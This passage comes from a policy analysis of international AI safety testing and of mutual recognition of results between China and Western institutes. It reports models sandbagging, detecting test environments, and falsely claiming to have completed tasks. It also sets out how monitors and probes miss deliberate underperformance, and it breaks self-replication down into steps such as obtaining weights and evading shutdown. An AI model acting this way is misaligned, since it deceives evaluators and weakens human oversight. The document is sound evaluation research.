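Figures from Japan's institute show how much the choice of grader can matter. The institute compared automatic and human grades on 400 Japanese answers from one of the models. The automatic grader found 41 answers unacceptable, while the human graders found 81, including those 41. The model therefore scored about 90% with the automatic grader and 80% with the human graders. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 85%, the result would have depended on which grades it used. A larger sample would not have helped, because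 the automatic grader would still have missed about half of the unacceptable answers.

The human graders did not always agree either. When the two models gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection, the English grader thought the answer too vague to act on, while the French grader thought it detailed enough. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers in a Canadian setting, where some requests meant to be malicious no longer were. Differences in law and culture should matter less in a test of weapons knowledge than in a test of acceptable speech. These differences would make it very hard for a Western institute to apply GB/T 45654, because the institute's testers would have to recognise violations of socialist core values.

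The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by Britain, in which the institutes agreed on prompts and software before they started. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling their results. The same document warns against treating the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release.

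### Agents and the number of attempts

Nine members tested agents in mid-2025. The United States was not listed as a participant, although the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate sets of tests.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed by refusing a malicious task, or by completing a harmless one without doing damage. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%. Grading was harder than in the multilingual exercise because the graders had to judge a series of actions. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the average disagreement between people and the two automatic graders at about 23% and 28%.

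A low rate of harmful behaviour did not always mean that an agent was safe. The Canadian team noticed that in Farsi the agents often started a harmful task but failed to finish it because they could not use the translated tools. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A single pass rate combines refusals and failures, so a regulator assessing dangerous capabilities would need to count them separately.

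UK AISI led the hacking tests, with the EU AI Office and Australia. The three teams tested two open-weight models on practice challenges from two public benchmarks. They agreed on a baseline, then each varied different settings. Changing the prompts or removing individual tools had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, led to almost no additional successes. These results are more reassuring than those from the 2024 exercise, since they suggest that many small differences between laboratories may not matter. But they apply to two fairly weak models, and stronger ones may make better use of a higher token limit, according to the report.

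The report is also inconsistent about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the statistical analysis, higher temperatures hurt the performance of Model E, but in the concluding section the affected model is Model F. An authority that relied only on the concluding section would draw the wrong conclusion about one of them.

The number of attempts can change a score much more. On one of the two benchmarks, each model solved about half of the tasks on some attempts but not others (49% for one model and 57% for the other). Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. A laboratory that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. A laboratory that allows ten attempts and counts any success has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of recording a success. The two laboratories can therefore report very different results for the same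 model without either making an error.

Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, can also lower scores. The testers found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but some of the failures may have been due more to these faults than to the model's ability.

### A network for measurement

The Network dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government, which took over as coordinator, attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The Network had worked on methods from the start, so the new name describes its work fairly well. It also makes the Network look less like a group that might declare a model too dangerous to release.

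American aims in the network are partly political, so a Chinese institute would have reason to doubt that it was welcome. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

In February 2026 the members published their points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that testers should decide in advance what they want to find out, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, give margins of error, and check transcripts for faults. These recommendations all respond to problems in the joint exercises. The members had not settled how flexible a report template should be, how to test a whole AI system instead of the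 model alone, or how much testers should disclose.

Disclosure is especially difficult for red-line tests. Another institute needs the questions to repeat a test exactly, but publishing questions about weapons could help people who want to cause harm, and developers could train their models on them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has proposed being as open as possible about methods while withholding sensitive material. That is probably the right compromise for public disclosure, but two governments that wanted to check each other's results would still need a private way to exchange the withheld material.

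The Network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. Under this guidance, testers should always grade every model's answers the same way. They may vary the prompts and settings to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. They should then record each change and its effect.

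This guidance would prevent the problem with the Japanese grades if everyone used the same grader and checked it against human graders. It would not remove the SQuAD2.0 gap, because the American and British testers could both say they had followed the guidance. It would at least show readers where the gap came from.

The document covers only tests that a computer can grade automatically, mainly tests of what a model knows or can do when asked a question. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much more a model helps people than an internet search does, and the interpretation of results. A test for self-replication has to test an agent, a test for weapons uplift needs a comparison with people who lack the model, and any verdict needs an interpretation. Red lines therefore depend mainly on tests that the Network has agreed least about. The Network refers readers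 to other guidance on agents and plans to give agents particular attention in its next documents.

### Has a model already replicated itself?

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had crossed the replication red line (*Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*). They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

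With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%. But a single success is enough to support the claim that these models could copy themselves under these conditions.

The weakness is in the test conditions. The models worked on a machine that already held their files, and they did not have to steal their weights from a company's servers, pay for computing power or hide from anyone. Copying files and starting a program is routine system administration, and an agent that can run software will often be able to do it. The Beijing red line also refers to replication without explicit human approval, but in this test the researchers had asked for it.

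UK AISI built its test, *RepliBench*, around the obstacles that the Fudan experiment left out. *RepliBench* breaks replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers, getting money or computing power, and keeping the copies from being shut down. It consists of 20 evaluations with 65 tasks, such as signing up for a cloud account, getting past an identity check, or making a copy that can copy itself. The testers ran everything in a closed environment and simulated outside services such as payment companies.

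When UK AISI tested seven frontier models, it concluded that none could yet do everything that replication requires. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model usually succeeds on any given attempt. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would score about 52%.

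UK AISI draws conclusions from RepliBench only when a model fails. A model that fails some of the components probably cannot replicate in the real world, and a developer could use that as evidence that the model is safe. A model that passes all of them may still be unable to combine them without being noticed. The Fudan experiment, by contrast, can show that a model has a basic ability but cannot show that a model is free of the wider danger.

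Scores on RepliBench have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models did best at getting money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. These figures are more than a year old, and a current frontier model would very likely score higher.

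In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory took a third approach. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets two thresholds for each danger: a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risk the laboratory considers intolerable. None of the recent models it tested had crossed a red line. On self-replication, most were below the yellow line, but some reasoning models were above it. A February 2026 update added a replication scenario with limited resources.

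Within eight months, one institution reported that open models had crossed the replication red line, and another in the same city reported that no recent model had crossed any red line. The researchers had used the same phrase for different thresholds, and national loyalties can't explain the disagreement. A treaty that simply banned models from "crossing the red line on self-replication" would not resolve the dispute.

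The hypothetical self-copying model from the first section would have crossed the red line by Fudan's standard. In RepliBench, its success would count towards one of the four abilities, and UK AISI would want results on the other three before drawing any conclusions about the real world, so a developer could truthfully cite whichever result it preferred.

### Broad coverage and familiar questions

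Other Chinese testers have aimed for breadth. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, released ForesightSafety Bench in early 2026 and has used it to test more than twenty models. It divides AI risks into 94 categories, ranging from basic safety and robots to catastrophic and existential risks. This breadth is good for finding areas that nobody has examined, but it makes the benchmark less suited to enforcing a red line, because each category gets less attention and a good average could hide a serious failure in one of them. No Western institute appears to have repeated the tests.

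CAISI has tested Chinese models itself, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the month after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI judged its overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about four months older.

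Z.ai had made a stronger claim about coding, placing GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI was cautious about this because of contamination, which happens when a model scores higher on a benchmark because it saw the questions or answers in training. CAISI therefore also used PortBench, a private programming test that it wrote itself.

| Programming test | Who can see the questions? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap |
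|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Anyone | 75.3% | 87.1% | 11.8 points |
| PortBench | Only CAISI | 41.7% | 60.7% | 19.0 points |

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 also scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. A wider gap would be expected if GLM-5.2 had benefited from contamination, but it isn't proof, because PortBench tests a different skill, rewriting programs in another programming language, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at that.

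A private test is also hard for anyone else to check. Z.ai or a Chinese regulator would have to trust CAISI's figure, and CAISI would face the same problem with a private Chinese test. Others can repeat a test with public questions, but the questions become less useful as developers train on them.

CAISI's choices affected other scores too. Its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other testers, probably because of differences in prompts, token budgets and scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt on the maths tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It ran the model on its own servers and warns that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, particularly for safeguards.

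To check that it had set up Z.ai's model correctly, CAISI first reran two benchmarks, one on science questions and one on maths, and got the same results that Z.ai had published. This is a small example of an American government laboratory confirming a Chinese company's figures. CAISI could do this because the weights and the questions were public and neither test involved a dangerous skill.

The same assessment shows how much results depend on the choice of test, even within one laboratory. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. When CAISI gave it ten tasks that required developing working attacks but had no stated criminal purpose, it never refused. Either result alone would mislead readers about whether the model's safeguards prevent it from helping with cyberattacks.

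### Two scores on either side of a line

Suppose two laboratories test a model in exactly the same way, with the same prompts, grader and number of attempts. They agree that the model crosses a red line if it can complete more than half of a large set of dangerous tasks, and each draws its own 100 tasks from the set at random. One laboratory finds that the model completes 46% of its tasks and would clear it, while the other finds 54% and would stop its release.

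The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate because of the luck of the draw. For a success rate *p* and *n* tasks it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.05

Each laboratory's score therefore has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Because both scores are uncertain, the difference between them is more uncertain than either one:

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points

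The observed 8-point difference is only slightly larger than this. Two competent laboratories testing the same model would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The two measurements are therefore compatible, even though the verdicts contradict each other. If the model's true rate were exactly 50%, the laboratories would reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

Adding tasks makes a test more reliable, but only slowly. If the true rate is 54%, a laboratory with 100 tasks will put the model on the wrong side of the line about one time in five. With 625 tasks, the standard error falls to 2 points and the laboratory will be wrong about one time in 44. RepliBench has 65 tasks, and the Network's agent exercise had 156 per language. Running the same 100 tasks many times is only a partial substitute, because it gives a more precise measure of how the model does on those tasks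 but not on others.

Laboratories with different scores can still reach the same verdict if they share a rule for doubtful cases. If the developer has to show that its model is below the line, each laboratory should clear the model only if the whole margin of error lies below 50%. With a margin of two standard errors, the scores could be as high as 56% and 64%, so neither laboratory would clear it. If the state has to prove that the model is above the line, the scores could be as low as 36% and 44%, so neither laboratory would block it. Choosing between the two rules is a political decision.

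This calculation covers only chance, not differences such as a grader that misses half of the bad answers or a team that writes a better prompt. Running more tasks doesn't reduce these differences, which were often larger than 5 points in the joint exercises. A bilateral agreement would therefore need to set the method before the sample size. CAICT's grades of low, medium and high risk would raise the same difficulty at each boundary.

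### When a model recognises the test

All of these figures assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. But when UK AISI ran RepliBench, it saw some models notice that they were in a simulated environment and then refuse to complete the task. Others claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises a quarter of them as tests and fails those on purpose. It will score 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, and appear safely below a red line set at 50%. Adding more tasks would make this figure more precise without correcting it. If a second laboratory's simulation is realistic enough that the model recognises only one task in 20, that laboratory will measure 57%. The two results would differ because one simulation is more realistic, and the higher score would be closer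 to the model's true ability.

A model can also look worse than it is when it recognizes a test. Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware of the simulation. Some agents took a harmful action while warning against doing so in the real world. One invented an identity for an official application and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. The agent might have refused if it had believed the application was real, or it might have used the simulation as an excuse.

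Institutes can agree on a result and still be wrong, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. If two institutes use the same software and the same simulated services, a model that recognises one test will recognise the other, and both institutes will get the same wrong answer. The shared tools that made the Network's results more consistent therefore also make shared errors more likely. Two laboratories that want to check each other should agree on the ability they are measuring and the grading, but build at least some of their test environments separately.

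The evidence on deliberate underperformance has become more worrying. In 2025 UK AISI reported that models could underperform on purpose when testers told them to, but that it had not caught one doing so unprompted. In September 2026 TC260's Framework 3.0 cited industry reports of models underperforming on purpose.

UK AISI has tried two ways of detecting when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Monitors read the model's answers and written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, and probes look for such signs in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitors got worse as the tasks became harder. On a larger model with a more complex task, both methods became less accurate, partly because deliberate failures can look like genuine mistakes. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, so an institute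 that can only send questions to a developer's servers cannot use them.

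## What mutual recognition of test results would require

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each authority accepts the other's test results instead of running its own tests. Governments have used these agreements for decades for products such as kettles and smart cards, and China takes part in some of them. No such agreement appears to cover dangerous capabilities in AI models. Western institutes could exchange results on frontier models now if governments and developers give them access to the models. China and the United States could agree on how to run some tests and could warn each other about their own models, but neither could yet rely on the other's assurance that a model is safe.

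### How recognition works for a kettle

Without mutual recognition, a German company that sells an electric kettle in Germany, Japan and China might have to pay for three sets of tests for the same risks of shock and fire. IECEE, the International Electrotechnical Commission's certification system for electrical equipment, removes most of this repetition. A laboratory in the system tests the kettle against an international standard, and a certification body issues a certificate based on the report. Certification bodies in other member countries use that report when they decide whether to grant their national marks. They can ask for extra tests where their country has declared a difference from the standard, for example because of its mains voltage.

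Without a common standard, a German pass and a Japanese pass would mean different things. The members also need competent laboratories, and most schemes define competence by ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. To be accredited under it, a laboratory must show that it is impartial, that its methods measure what they are supposed to, that it knows its margin of error, and that its records would let someone else repeat the work. A laboratory that reports a pass or a fail also needs a decision rule, which specifies how it treats a result too close to the limit to be certain. Two AI institutes would need such a rule if they scored the same model at 46% and 54% against a red line at 50%.

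Accreditation alone would require each country to trust the other's accreditors, so members of these schemes also assess one another. Every few years, experts from other countries visit each accreditor, read its files and watch its staff at work. If they find serious faults, the other members can suspend recognition until the accreditor corrects them.

AI testing has only the beginnings of what mutual recognition would require. The Network's joint exercises resemble the comparisons that accredited laboratories run to check one another, and its first guidance document could become a standard for simple benchmarks. An accreditor would have little to assess in tests for self-replication, because the institutes have not agreed on a method.

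### China's place in three existing arrangements

China is a full participant in IECEE. The China Quality Certification Centre issues certificates under the scheme and accepts reports from abroad. But a foreign report alone is not enough to sell many electrical products in China, because they also need the country's compulsory certification mark. A Chinese certification body decides whether to grant the mark, usually after a factory inspection.

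IECEE certificates for consumer electronics mostly cover hazards such as shock and fire. A router can pass all the safety tests and still be barred from another country's telephone network. In November 2022, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new equipment from Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds, regardless of its electrical safety results.

The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) created a broader arrangement, which a merged body called the Global Accreditation Cooperation took over in 2026. Its members, the organisations that accredit laboratories, evaluate one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. China's national accreditation service is a signatory, and so is the accreditation programme of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. NIST therefore already accepts that Chinese accreditors are competent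 to assess laboratories that make ordinary measurements.

ILAC's arrangement does not oblige any regulator to use a foreign result, and security concerns can easily override it, as the FCC has shown. In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising test laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control, and that September it took action against several with links to the Chinese government. These laboratories had needed accreditation to get on the FCC's list, but the FCC objected to their owners, which better technical work could not have changed. A Chinese state academy such as CAICT would presumably be rejected for the same reason.

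The closest precedent for AI is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which about 30 countries recognise security certificates for products such as firewalls and operating systems. The United States participates through a programme run by the National Security Agency. China is not a member, although it has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336. Chinese and Western evaluators therefore work from largely the same text, but neither side recognises the other's certificates.

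The members have also limited which of one another's certificates they recognise. The Common Criteria grade the depth of an evaluation from 1 to 7. Until 2014 members recognised certificates up to level 4. Since then they have recognised them only up to level 2, unless the product was evaluated against detailed requirements that the members' experts wrote together. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement, which makes a certificate from abroad harder to rely on. A member may also decline to recognise a certificate when the product will protect classified information.

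A smaller group of European countries went further under a separate agreement. They recognised each other's certificates up to level 4 for products in general, and up to level 7 for smart cards and some other hardware, where their laboratories had long worked together on attack methods. This is encouraging for the AI institutes of allied countries because it suggests that a few laboratories can recognise each other's results on demanding tests after years of joint work on a narrow subject. But those countries started from a mature standard, and chips change more slowly than frontier models.

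### Four degrees of recognition

Countries can benefit from sharing much less than the kind of safety certificate issued for a kettle. For example, one country's institute could share its finding that a model can copy itself to a rented server.

| What the countries share | What the others do with the finding | Among allies | Between China and the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Run the same test themselves | Already under way | Feasible where the test contains no weapons secrets |
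| Results, as information | Read the result and decide whether to act or test | Feasible, if testers get access | Feasible for warnings about a country's own models |
| Reports, accepted in place of a test | Treat the report as their own | Possible for a few narrow tests after years of joint work | Unrealistic for closed models |
| Decisions to block | Keep the model off their market because the first country has | Inside the EU only | Unrealistic |

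The risk of accepting a foreign test report also depends on whether the model passed. Wrongly accepting a pass lets a dangerous model reach the public, while wrongly accepting a failure delays the release of a harmless one. A cautious country could therefore accept foreign failures but still run its own tests before clearing any model.

The credibility of a test result also depends on whose model was tested. A government has commercial reasons to exaggerate the dangers of a rival country's models and to play down the dangers of domestic ones. It has little to gain from inventing a failure in a domestic model. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese model had crossed a red line, American officials could reasonably believe it, but they would have good reason to doubt a report that the model was safe.

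### What allies could accept from one another

The Western institutes share methods through the Network, and in 2024 the British and American institutes published joint results on two models. But *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, City AM, 25 September 2026) reports that the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them.

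Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and said access was at first limited to American organisations. According to Koopman, a senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure the systems were secure before allies received them, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the policy was probably newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

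On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had responded to questions. Washington made the request informally and apparently dropped it the same way, so nothing obvious would prevent it from making the same request for the next model.

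I would not read this as evidence that the Americans distrust British tests.

The official cited the security of the models, and nobody in the published accounts questioned UK AISI's competence. Britain would lose little by letting the Americans test first if it received the results with the model a few days later. The larger problem is that Washington stopped publishing CAISI's results on American models and has not released the metrics of its voluntary testing framework, so an ally that has to wait for the model and can't see the first tester's report has no results to recognise.

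An agreement among allies would therefore have to guarantee access to models before it dealt with results. The developer's home country could keep the right to test first, within a fixed period, and would then send the other institutes its report and permission to test. If it wanted to withhold the model for longer, it would have to give them a reason. The institutes could then exchange results without new powers over developers.

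Accepting a foreign report in place of a test is harder, partly because few allied authorities require a test that a report could replace. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, so it could perhaps choose British testers or treat a British report as a reason to open an evaluation. Either would be useful, but the Commission would still be following its own procedure, with foreign help.

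Full acceptance can take two decades even between friendly regulators, as it did for medicines. In 1998 the European Union and the United States agreed in principle to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but they did so only after renegotiating the agreement and assessing each other's inspectorates. The US Food and Drug Administration did not finish recognizing all the EU's national authorities until July 2019. Both sides kept the right to inspect factories themselves. AI institutes may move faster because they are few and already work together, but their tests go out of date much faster than the rules for drug factories.

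Among these countries, only EU members have given up deciding separately whether a model must be withdrawn. If the Commission orders a withdrawal, the order applies in all 27 member states, which share a legislature and a court that can correct mistakes. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU have no comparable arrangement with one another.

A foreign decision about a hosted model can take effect in a country that has not agreed to recognize it. When the US Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched the model off worldwide, including for users in Britain and France, whose governments had no say. An agreement to accept each other's decisions would matter mainly when the developer's own government does nothing, or when copies of an open model are on servers in several countries.

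### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout. The difference hardly matters for an incident channel, but mutual recognition of test results would require both governments to define terms such as "replication" in the same way, and their failure to settle on a name for the technology suggests that this will take time.

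The channel could in theory carry test results, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what one side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A laboratory finding may not count as an incident, although a warning would be most useful at that stage. If CAISI found that an unreleased American model could copy itself, for example, nothing would have happened yet outside the laboratory.

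In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the American side's expectation, and it covered sharing test methods. The reported remarks did not extend to exchanging test results or accepting them.

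The Shenzhen meeting nine days later produced no public agreement on testing. Bessent's account of it concerned human involvement in military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety but did not specify any, so the phrase is a weak basis for expecting common tests. There appears to be no published account of a November exchange on test methods. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

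The wider US-China relationship makes even modest steps difficult. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mutual mistrust and accusations of AI theft, although the experts it cites see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. After Shenzhen, Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said America's technological lead was the best defence against them. The Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips the same week.

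In these conditions I expect the two governments to manage to exchange methods for a few uncontroversial tests, and perhaps warnings about their own models. A warning somewhat embarrasses the sender and gives the recipient time to prepare. But American officials could accept a clean report on a closed model only if they trusted the Chinese laboratory, the developer that supplied the model and the ministry above them both. Chinese officials would have the same doubts about CAISI, whose staff are said to have been reporting informally to a White House office.

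Open-weight models are an exception, because either side can download the model and repeat the test. CAISI has already reproduced two of the scores that the Chinese developer Z.ai published for GLM-5.2. Neither country has to trust the other's results for such a model, so an agreement would mainly help them understand why their results differ.

### Where China and the West could agree on a test

Standards committees are the least political venue. Singapore has proposed a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for assessing generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text. The draft is part of a series on AI testing from a joint committee of the two main international standards organisations. China and the United States both participate in that committee. China could adopt the finished text as a national standard, as it did with the Common Criteria.

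The draft's scope limits its use for red lines, because a test for self-replication has to give the model tools. International standards are also public, so they cannot contain secret questions, and they usually take several years to write. A standard could still specify prompts, automatic grading and much else that made the Network's early results differ. Governments would have to decide what score is too dangerous.

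China has proposed its own venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at the World AI Conference in July 2025. China says the organization would coordinate AI development and governance and give developing countries a larger role. Countries without a testing institute could benefit from a forum that circulates results, much as some members of the Common Criteria arrangement accept certificates without issuing any.

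Peer assessment by an organisation that China founded and hosts would be a poor starting point for mutual recognition with the United States, China's main rival. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that Washington opposes global regulation of AI, and an American laboratory is unlikely to submit to such an assessment. A Chinese institute, for its part, could hardly regard the Network as neutral.

CnAISDA is the obvious Chinese counterpart for talks about testing methods, although the US has blacklisted one of its members, which would complicate the talks for Americans. CnAISDA has no power over developers, so a Western institute that sent it an alarming result would also need to know that the CAC had received the result.

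Singapore may be the most practical host. Its institute has led several of the Network's joint exercises, and Singapore has working relations with both Washington and Beijing. It could hold the test software, run the same tests as a third laboratory and report where the other two laboratories' results differ.

### Objections and replies

Secrecy would largely rule out mutual recognition of weapons tests, because governments keep the most important ones secret and some of the testers' baselines may be classified. Existing mutual recognition arrangements leave sensitive matters out. A first AI agreement could do the same and begin with self-replication, which testers can measure with ordinary computers and fictitious accounts. For weapons, a country could warn others that one of its own models had crossed its threshold, without revealing the test questions. The recipient could not check the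 warning but would seldom have reason to suspect it was false.

Even harmless questions lose their value if they leak to the other side's developers. The two sides could agree on a description of the tasks and have each laboratory write its own questions, instead of exchanging question banks. They would then calibrate the two sets on older open-weight models that both can download. If ten such models score on average eight points lower on the Chinese set, both sides can treat that set as roughly eight points harder and can see how much the gap varies from model to model. Separate sets also reduce the risk that a model recognises one test and deceives both laboratories.

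Each laboratory could also publish a cryptographic hash of its questions before testing. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The laboratory could later show the questions to an agreed inspector, who would check them against the hash. This would reveal whether the laboratory had swapped in easier questions after seeing the results, but not whether the original questions were good.

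Distrust between rivals is a more serious problem, but the United States and the Soviet Union once made progress on a similar one. In 1974 they agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. American officials later accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. Experts disputed how to estimate the size of a Soviet explosion from distant seismic readings, because the rock beneath the two countries' test sites carries shock waves differently. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The treaty took effect in 1990, after the two governments negotiated new verification rules.

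Joint tests of an open-weight model could serve a similar purpose at far lower cost, since each side would learn how the other's instruments behave on the same object. The comparison is weaker for closed models because, unlike an explosion, a model may detect that it is being tested, and its developer can replace it with another version afterwards. Before accepting a report on a closed model, either country would need proof that the tested model was the one the developer later released. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, introduced in the first section, examines this kind of problem, but governments have not adopted a solution.

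China and the West also regulate different harms. The CAC mainly reviews content, while CAISI looks for dangerous capabilities. But mutual recognition need not cover a whole regulatory system. IECEE members recognise reports on a common core of tests and keep their national differences, and an AI agreement could similarly leave all 31 content risks in GB/T 45654 to China. The common core would be small and would probably include self-replication and some forms of hacking, which both TC260 and Western institutes have identified as dangers.

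The parties would have to agree on the test conditions before they argued about the result, as two Shanghai institutions showed when they reached conflicting verdicts on replication.

### The smallest workable arrangement

A first agreement could cover only self-replication, which would not involve weapons secrets. It could start with models whose weights are already public, so nobody would need a developer's permission to test them. CAISI or UK AISI could take part for the West and the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT for China, with Singapore as host.

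1. The laboratories write down which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, how they remove its safeguards and what counts as a working copy. They also agree on a decision rule for doubtful results.
2. Each laboratory writes its own tasks to this description, publishes their hash and tests the same few older models, at least two from each country. The laboratories then exchange logs and explain their differences.
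3. They repeat the exercise on each important new open-weight model within a month of its release and send one another the results in a fixed format.
4. Each government undertakes to use the incident channel within, say, 72 hours if it learns that a model from one of its own developers has crossed the agreed threshold. This would include closed and unreleased models.
5. The government that receives a warning confirms it and names the authority responsible for acting on it. It remains free to decide what to do.
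6. Either side can suspend its participation if it gives its reasons in writing.

The agreement would not give anyone the power to block a model. The laboratories would also start testing only after a model's weights were published, too late for the results to prevent publication. If the first year went well, developers of open-weight models could be asked to submit them before release, when a result could still change the decision to release them.

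Sampling error roughly determines how closely the laboratories' scores should agree. If each laboratory uses 400 comparable tasks and a model succeeds on about half of them, each score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance alone would then only occasionally produce a gap of more than 7 points. If larger gaps kept appearing after the laboratories had compared their logs and allowed for the difficulty of their tasks, their tests would not be measuring the same ability, and exchanging results would confuse regulators more than help them.

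Other signs of failure would be political. A laboratory might withhold its logs whenever a result embarrassed a national champion. A government might cite the shared results to justify new export controls or advertise its own models, which would give the other side a reason to stop sharing its results. Warnings might arrive only after journalists had reported the problem.

If neither government sent a warning for a year, it would be hard to tell whether no model had crossed the threshold or both governments had decided not to mention it. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline send regular test messages to check that the line works, and the operators of the AI channel could run similar drills. Drills would confirm that someone answers, but not that a government reports what its laboratories find. The clearest evidence against the arrangement would come from outside it, for instance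 if independent researchers showed that a model had crossed the threshold months earlier and that its government had known but sent no warning.
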